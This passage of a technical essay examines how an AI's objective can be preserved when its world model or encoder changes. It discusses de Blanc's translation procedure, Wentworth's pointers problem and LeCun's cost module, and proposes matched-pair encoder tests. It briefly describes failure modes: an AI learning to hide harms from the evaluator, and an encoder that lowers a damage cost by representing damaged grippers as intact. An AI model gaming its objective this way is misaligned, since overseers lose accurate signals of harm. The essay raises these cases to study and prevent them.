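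1. Start with random values for $F$ and $G$.
2. For each action, translate a new state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction, then do the same in the other direction.
3. Check in both directions whether the translated states predict the same sensor readings.
4. Adjust $F$ and $G$ by small steps to reduce the total mismatch.
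5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states in its mixture.

Following his description, the mismatch is

$$\sum_x \Big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, G T_0^x F) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, F T_1^x G)\Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 F) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 G),$$

where $D$ measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible.

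In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four cells, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the procedure matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the new middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells. The new right-hand end therefore received a utility of 1 and every other cell received 0, which is the desired result.

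de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It is too slow for large models, and the search can stop at a poor translation, as it did in some of the ten runs. There is also a problem that a better search would not solve, because the mismatch does not depend on the utility. Suppose both models contain a hidden switch that affects neither the sensors nor anything else in the model. A translation that reverses the switch has exactly the same mismatch as the correct one. If the utility depends on the switch, the procedure may therefore turn the objective into its opposite. And if the new model merges two old states with different utilities, the merged state can receive only an average, just as with a reward head.

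The procedure assumes that someone has written down both models. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) considers the case where the old model is in a person's head. People care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Wentworth calls these latent variables, meaning unobserved variables in a person's model of the world, not the output of an encoder. People care about the true values of these variables and not just their own estimates; for example, they want others to be happy and not just look happy.

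This is a problem for any method that learns an objective from human judgements. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but may not notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI could conclude that the person wants such killings kept out of the news. Similarly, if a user wants the lamp off to save electricity and scores images by eye, a lamp that is on under a thick cloth gets the same score as one that is off.

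Some variables in a person's model may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The AI's predictions may be wrong if it uses the person's model, but the objective may be undefined if it uses a better one. He thinks many concepts do have counterparts, because a concept like "tree" picks out a pattern that helps with prediction and that a very different mind could also find. But he offers no general way to identify the counterpart. Even an encoder that merges no states, and so keeps every possible reward, would not identify which one the user means.

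### Costs that read the latent state

LeCun (2022) proposed an architecture for autonomous agents that depends on such a connection, combining a learned world model with built-in motivation. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a cost module computes a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and covers things like damage to the agent and violations of behavioural constraints. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. In slides for a 2022 talk, LeCun writes both parts as functions of the state, and the planner adds up the cost of every predicted state. The agent can therefore take account of what happens along the way, which it could not do with only a single goal image.

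If the state in these functions is the output of a learned encoder, the encoder must be reward-preserving for every intrinsic cost. If the encoder maps a damaged gripper and an intact one to the same state, a hard-wired damage cost has the same value for both. The critic cannot correct this, because it learns from the intrinsic cost.

The latent numbers also have to keep their meaning. Suppose the first number in a two-number latent state represents damage and the second represents brightness, and a designer bases a damage cost on the first number. Further training could rotate the latent state by a quarter turn, so that the first number represents brightness. The prediction error and SIGReg would stay the same if the predictor rotated too, but the agent would now avoid bright or dark rooms. The designer can refit the cost whenever the encoder changes, or freeze the encoder before adding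 the cost, but a frozen encoder can't learn to represent anything new.

All the cost functions in LeCun's slides are differentiable, so the designer could also use them to train the encoder. Training it to predict measured damage would help preserve the relevant information. It would be a mistake to train the encoder to minimize the cost, because it could do so by representing damaged grippers as intact.

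A cost for damage can be checked against a sensor, but kindness, one of the qualities claimed for agents of this design, is much harder to express as a function of latent numbers. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the architecture might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost.

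### Testing the encoder with matched pairs

If a designer knows of a feature the objective may depend on, they can test directly whether an encoder keeps it by comparing its encodings of observations that differ only in that feature. For example, a simulator can render the same scene with a lamp on and off. With a real robot, someone can take a picture, flip the switch and take another.

The distance between the two latent states needs something to compare it with, because camera noise alone will make it greater than zero. A suitable measure is

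$$S = \frac{\|\phi(o_{\text{on}}) - \phi(o_{\text{off}})\|}{\|\phi(o_{\text{on}}) - \phi(o'_{\text{on}})\|},$$

where $o'_{\text{on}}$ is a second picture of the scene with the lamp still on. The designer would average the bottom line over several repeated pictures. If $S$ is close to 1, switching the lamp changes the latent state no more than noise does. The designer should compute $S$ in many different scenes and look at the lowest values as well as the average, which can hide local failures just as a probe's score can. By the bound for nearly merged states, the distance itself also limits how well any reward head can do.

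An ordinary probe can suggest that the encoder kept the lamp's state when it did not. If the lamp is usually on in recordings made at night, the probe may predict its state from the dark window. In a matched pair, only the lamp differs, so the probe cannot use the window to tell the two apart. Toso and colleagues' plots of the same maze states under different backgrounds are a version of this test for the background, which the encoder was meant to ignore.

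If the encoder passes, the designer can apply the same actions to both latent states and check whether the predicted states stay apart, since the planner works with predictions. For a planner that uses a goal image, the designer should also compare the distance between the two states with the distance produced by changes the user doesn't care about, like the moved mug in the earlier example.

Some pairs will fail because the camera does not capture the difference between them. A lamp that is off and a lamp that is on under a thick cloth may produce identical images, which no encoder can tell apart. The robot would need another source of information, such as a meter on the lamp's power supply.
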